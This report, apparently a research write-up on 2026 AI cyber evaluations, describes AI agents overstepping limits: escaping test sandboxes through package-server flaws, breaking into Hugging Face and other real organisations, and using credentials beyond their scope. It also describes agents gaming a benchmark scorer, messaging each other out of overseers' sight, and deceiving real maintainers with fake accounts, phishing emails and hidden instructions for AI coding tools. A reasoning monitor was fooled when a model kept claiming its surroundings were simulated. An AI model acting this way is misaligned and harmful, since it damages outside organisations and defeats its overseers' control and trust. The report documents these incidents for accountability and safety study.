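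This problem affects the test, not the model's ability, so a better model can't solve it. Testers have to keep replacing old flaws with new ones, as OpenAI did.

### From weak networks to a hardened one

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than exploit a single flaw.

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results for the newer version and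 for GPT-5.5.

| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

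According to Epoch AI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger at cyber tasks than an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Some people concluded from the early version that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the partners' version roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months.

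AISI had also underestimated how quickly models' cyber capabilities were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The spring ranges had an important weakness. As The Decoder pointed out, they had no active defenders or security monitoring, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They also contained a route that AISI had planted for the models to find.

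AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range to be more realistic, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls and no planted attack route.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, keeps its office, management and research systems separate, and runs automated protection software on its machines. Each agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

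*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models designed experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

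Several of the test conditions made the attack easier:

- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines.
- No people or AI systems were watching for the attack or responding to it.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems only had patches from before September 2026.

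Because of the setup error, the test can't show whether the models would have got through the outer machines. But the rest of the attack still wasn't easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. Zero Energy also differs from most real networks, which are larger, rely on cloud services and contain neglected old systems. Some of these differences could help an attacker. AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve the results.

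The most important gap in AISI's tests is the lack of human defenders. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack. Zero Energy's automated protection is an improvement on the spring ranges, but AISI's results still don't show whether any model can beat a team that is actively defending its network.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model meets OpenAI's definition of this level if it can either write working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion.

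AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The difference can be large. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools. But people also try to trick models into helping. OpenAI reports that in its tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

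### Whether finding flaws has improved as much

It is harder to say how much better models have become at finding flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that every benchmark for this skill either was too easy for the best models or also tested exploitation.

Tests on real software have given conflicting results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The increase could partly reflect a more thorough search. In curl, a data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

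Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are making fewer false reports and judging severity better. The model's skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows what an attacker could do with it.

Anthropic's own checks support the claim about false reports more strongly than the claim about severity. By May 2026, Anthropic and outside security firms had assessed 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had said. In an earlier check of 198 reports, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

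### Smaller and open-weight models

Small models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw, as Fort's tests showed, but they have not matched Mythos Preview's exploitation results. GLM-5.1 was the only open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the ExploitGym results. It exploited four of the 898 flaws, but none of those four when the defences were on. It refused 23 tasks, which is too few to explain the gap.

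GLM-5.1's score dates from May 2026, so it is weak evidence about open-weight models released since then. Cheng and colleagues predicted that month that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. GPT-6 Astra has already passed Mythos Preview's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but OpenAI controls access to it and can block misuse. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people download it.

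## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several of its models on the ExploitGym benchmark, some of the agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its models were responsible.

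### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI uses results from tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI left its filters off, as is usual in such tests.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and describes it as about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

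Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program from JFrog that stores software packages and fetches new ones. OpenAI ran its own copy, which many sandboxes shared. The agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used the service to exchange messages.

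### Warning signs in May and June

The problem began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it.

By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage in July still did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

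Also on 26 May, agents in a separate experiment, some of which were allowed to browse the internet, found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had left exposed online. They used tokens to create a repository (a store for files) on Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

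On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were exchanging messages and using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI's best chance to prevent agents from breaking into Hugging Face probably came two weeks earlier, when the responders found the same kind of behaviour in the same test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

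### The outage and the restart

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access and created an account. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given them this access and built a new copy. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

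OpenAI had repaired the damage but had not recognised that agents would look for another way out. The new copy of Artifactory had other flaws that nobody knew about. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of testing, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

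On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run the CyberGym benchmark. They were looking for solutions to their own tasks. They found none, but kept control of the application and used it as a base for later attacks. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

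Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed such files, and Hugging Face's system exposed some of its credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on the system. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of it to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines).

The agents spent 12 July collecting more credentials and private data. On 13 July they downloaded private source code and proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's code repositories. The change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

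Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the summary of its reconstruction quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. This total includes preparation on other companies' systems. Saturday 11 July was by far the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents were inside for about two and a half days and found a new way in whenever defenders closed an old one.

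### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from large numbers of security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used. It thought the model could be either an open-weight one or a commercial one that someone had tricked into helping. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

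The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the company may have responded more slowly because the attack happened over a weekend.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own investigation began two days later with an alert about agents' activity inside its systems. The agents were still active at that point, and some of the most serious damage to OpenAI came after the alert.

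| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's account of a talk that OpenAI gave in August (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

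OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on 19 July, but the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's monitoring did not identify that intrusion as it happened, and the company made the connection only with Hugging Face's help.

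### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the parts of its live system that process datasets. They also affected at least three other parties, including OpenAI.

| Party | What the agents reached | What they did not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production workers, full control of at least one machine, four private code repositories and five customer datasets | Other customers' models, datasets and applications, and published software packages |
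| A customer of Modal | Full control of the environment running one application | Modal's own platform |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI has not named | One account, which the agents used to store data and attack tools | The rest of the service, as far as OpenAI could find |
| OpenAI | Administrator control of a research cluster, and 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products |

OpenAI's models also looked at accounts on two further services during the incident, without changing anything or using them against Hugging Face.

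The credentials taken from Hugging Face would have given the agents access to much more than they used. The credentials covered databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging system. An attacker who wanted to steal customers' work or spread malicious software could have done far more harm with the same access.

The five customer datasets appear to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym. The files the agents downloaded included a private 731-megabyte CyberGym dataset. Apart from these datasets, Hugging Face found that the only customer records the agents had read were technical details of searches. Some of the private data left Hugging Face's control, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

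The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. On the same day, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra but was trained differently. OpenAI reports that the attack on its own systems did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

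### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score on ExploitGym. Hugging Face inferred from its records that they broke in to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. A month later, Wijk and colleagues judged instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But some of them had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected to fail its second check, which tested whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped material on Hugging Face from other ExploitGym runs would show them how the check worked.

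OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding it. The intrusion therefore did not improve their scores.

The missing check also makes the results harder to trust. If OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, it would have counted cheating as success, and the scores would overstate the models' skill unless someone reviewed them separately.

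The investigators' explanation of the motive is better supported than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions, while the investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning. The two explanations overlap, because the agents were looking for anything that would help them pass. Why the agents were willing to go so far is a separate question that involves both their training and tasks that may have been impossible.

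### What became of the flaws

The agents had found several zero-days, and OpenAI reported the ones in Artifactory to JFrog. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, announced a fix for all customers. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the release notes credit OpenAI with eight CVEs. The agents may not have used all eight in the incident, because OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found during its later review.

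JFrog could protect its cloud customers itself. Organisations that run their own copy of Artifactory, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version, so some may have remained exposed after the fix came out.

JFrog praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws "responsibly and immediately". That is fair if we count from when OpenAI's security staff understood what they had found. But OpenAI's agents had used one flaw to become administrators on 26 June, ten days before OpenAI reported it, and JFrog could not fix the flaw during that time.

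Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in its dataset processing by the time it announced the attack on 16 July. As well as zero-days, the agents used an N-day (a publicly known vulnerability) in Linux. They adapted a published exploit for it to take control of one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July.

### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main facts, and some of their evidence is independent. Hugging Face had its own system logs and records it recovered from the application the agents had used as a base. These support the dates of the intrusion and the finding that it reached little customer data. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent, probably because the company could see the actions more easily than it could tell how many agents took them.

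The review by Wijk and colleagues is the best outside evidence on the number of agents and their motive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning. They estimate their data covers just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity from 7 to 13 July.

But OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. The review did not cover the earlier warning signs, the breach of OpenAI's own systems, the full extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could not run the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

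The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. The investigators checked samples by hand, but warn that other errors probably remain.

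They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The figure of 41 workers and the account of the missed warnings therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's word. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The account of the warnings is still fairly credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence that it could have acted sooner.

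### Investigations and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why the authorities were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. But the worm's author released it deliberately, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

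Government investigations followed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed a Republican-led Senate investigation in September. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident and asked a court to order changes at the company, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

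## What happened in the tests that had access to the internet?

OpenAI's agents had to get out of their sandboxes before they could attack Hugging Face. In several other tests, the agents could already reach the internet. In some of them, the testing company Irregular had left the connection open by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real organisations' systems. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and one of them tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

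### How Anthropic found its incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline. It found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on 30 July.

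The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Six of them led to attacks on real organisations, four on the same company and one on each of two others. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest attack was in April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

This search missed a fourth attack, from January 2026. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the records in August while preparing material for METR, which is reviewing the incidents independently.

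Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to judge the records of other Claude models. Anthropic also tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed one of the four incidents. The monitor accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated because the model had repeated it so often.

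### The four attacks by Claude models

All four attacks happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were in scope. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic called the most serious harm of the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its task was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the right target about 1,800 times without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name.

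The model broke into the real company's web application, downloaded the email addresses of all its users, read private chats and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, it described the users as real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise and continued until the company's system stopped responding. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company. In July, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data, but it disclosed the deletion of the user's account only in its later report.

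Claude Mythos 5 also had a fictional company as its target. It decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software, and wait for the company to install it. The model spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that carrying out this plan on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

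The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware, so ordinary users were probably not harmed. But one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the run reached its time limit.

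An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the test because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine online and scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' targets, broke into a real company's system, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the system remotely.

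This model did stop its attack, after noticing a real company's name and deciding that the company was out of scope. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, determined that it could no longer complete the task and tried to quit. The quit command did not work because Anthropic had set up the test incorrectly. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run.

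Between these attempts to quit, the model kept looking for a way to finish the task. It found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation, took administrator control of it and collected more credentials. It also changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The attack ended only when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others because the model tried to quit. That is a fair reason to worry less about the model, but a working quit command would probably have prevented the harm.

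Anthropic has changed its view of how much the models were at fault. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure in how the models were trained to behave. In a later report, it said that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

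Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its tests had also gone wrong. The models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment and were told they had no internet access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real one. OpenAI has not named the model but says it appears to have exploited a basic flaw. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI announced the incident on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

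Meta confirmed a similar incident the next day. According to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), the model, Muse Spark, exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*.

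Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google did not confirm this until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. In all three cases, it stopped once it identified the target as a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information.

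Google had known about the break-ins since July. It said it had not thought them worth disclosing because Gemini did no harm and stopped immediately. Google contacted the affected companies, but the public and other testers also had an interest in knowing, because the number of developers involved showed how widespread the problem was.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the test with the clashing names. The test was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from the company's live database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name isn't already in use, but they missed a real website that used it because the site was obscure.

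The instructions gave the model the simulated company's internal addresses. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, the model targeted the real website instead, usually after hundreds of steps. In one case, a model moved on to another site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials.

Irregular says that fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations lead to a real attack. Anthropic's first search found six attacks in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even a rate this low leads to real attacks when there are enough runs, and Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within two or three days.

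The attacks were also hard to spot because a monitoring tool that looks for hacking will raise the alarm constantly during a hacking test. To pick out a real attack, the tool would need a list of the test's targets.

Irregular writes that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and only the one with Opus 4.7 depended on a shared name. When Mythos 5 published its package, it had no information about the security company it would harm. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of these attacks, while a better check on names would have prevented only some.

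Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. But Sabin reports that a source told Axios that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically did have internet access. If the source is right, the connection may have been normal for Irregular while the developers were telling their models that it did not exist.

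The number of organisations harmed is unclear because the developers' counts probably overlap. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same website. Anthropic noticed that others had already been inside the systems of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, and suspects that the intruders were other AI agents. One user account there had the address "ctf@example.com", and CTF commonly stands for capture-the-flag.

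Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The published details support this. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, the models in Irregular's tests did not have to break out of a sandbox, and they mostly used weak passwords, exposed credentials and simple flaws. The website with the clashing name lacked several common protections, and Irregular says that most leading models could easily exploit it, so these incidents are poor evidence of the models' skill.

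### AISI's test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare one of its existing cyber ranges with a new one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
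| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, far more often than models did in Irregular's tests. The two rates are not directly comparable, partly because AISI also counted milder actions, such as misusing accounts on outside services. AISI's runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

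A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort. To solve the challenge, the agent searched the internet for words connected with it. It found a real open-source project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. The agent then proposed a change that contained malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because it targets software that other people rely on. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code would have become part of the project.

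The agent put pressure on the maintainers to accept the change. According to extracts from AISI's technical report in a post by Willison (2026), it created a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names. The Record describes these messages as phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into doing something harmful. The agent also wrote hidden instructions for any AI coding tools used by the maintainers or other developers, to get the tools to run its code.

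A member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment for examining malware. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but the isolation protected the person's other systems. Someone then warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware.

The agent denied it. It planned to defend the change from its second account a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent, and then thanked that account for checking the code. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer was not persuaded and refused the change.

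Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was still in a fictional test. That uncertainty affects how to judge the model, but a maintainer who receives such messages faces the same risk whatever the agent believed.

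GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. In the first, it used a GitHub credential that another developer's model had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. That model was almost certainly Mythos 5, since no other company's model went out of scope. In the second, it tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The attack was meant for the test range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone outside connected to the server.

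### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal on GitHub. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. GitHub then helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

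The response to the alert was fast, but the out-of-scope activity had started up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The maintainer and a stranger who became suspicious kept the malicious code out of the project, and neither had agreed to take part in a test. AISI acknowledges that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases.

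AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect. The agent got into a stranger's isolated environment and took up the time of people who had to deal with its proposal and messages.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, but not at all surprised that they attacked real targets under those conditions. Attacks were not inevitable, since Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of its 43 runs and five models did so every time. AISI's instructions also set a scope, unlike Anthropic's in the Irregular tests. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

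### Cases that outsiders found

More incidents came to light in the autumn, and this time outsiders often found them first. Willison keeps a running list of incidents. In September, four researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis (websites that anyone can edit). The agents appear to have been working on a web research task that allowed them some internet access. Three of the researchers then reported that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack.

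The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents, heavy traffic and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents on outside websites. Two sources told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's site. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. This shows that Anthropic's agents had affected outsiders on occasions other than the four attacks, though it is consistent with the company's claim that its large search found nothing else as serious.

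The incidents involving wikis and visa forms show that agents can cause trouble on real websites outside capture-the-flag exercises, even when nobody has asked them to hack anything. The discoveries about OpenAI also show that relying on developers to report their own incidents is not always enough.

### The test incidents compared

| Tester | Model | Internet access | What the model affected | Who noticed |
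|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | An outside organisation's machine and one person's private data | Anthropic, in August |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | A company's user data, including a deleted account | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | 15 systems that installed its package, and a security company's database | PyPI removed the package, and Anthropic found the cause in July |
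| Anthropic, with Irregular | Internal research model | Open by mistake | A company's system and files | Anthropic, in July |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | Not named | Open by mistake | A website and its data | Irregular, in July |
| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark | Open by mistake | A company's systems | Irregular, which told developers in late July |
| Irregular, for Google | Gemini | Open by mistake | Three companies' systems, with no data reported taken | Irregular, which told developers in late July |
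| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Allowed on purpose | An open-source project's maintainers and a stranger's isolated environment | A member of the public, a maintainer and AISI's security team |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Allowed on purpose | Accounts on outside services | AISI, in its review after the alert |

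## Why did the models go beyond their tests, and what lowers the risk?

Testers made mistakes that let agents reach real organisations, and gave some agents tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. Both contributed to the attacks but don't fully explain them, because some models attack far more often than others in the same situation. Misalignment explains the rest, which means a model does not reliably act as its developer intends or respect the limits people set for it.

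### Faulty test set-ups

An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a real company. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if Irregular's tests had been offline, as intended. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

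The instructions also misled the models. Anthropic's tests told Claude that it had no internet access, so when Claude found a working connection, it had some reason to suspect that the websites it could see were fake. AISI set a scope but did not specifically tell its agents not to deceive people or use the internet against them. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

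The testers had told the models to break into computers and had switched off the filters that normally prevent this, which may seem enough to explain the attacks. Anthropic's standard filters would have stopped all three of the incidents the company disclosed in July. But they would also have stopped the tests almost immediately, because the instructions for a hacking exercise are enough to trigger them.

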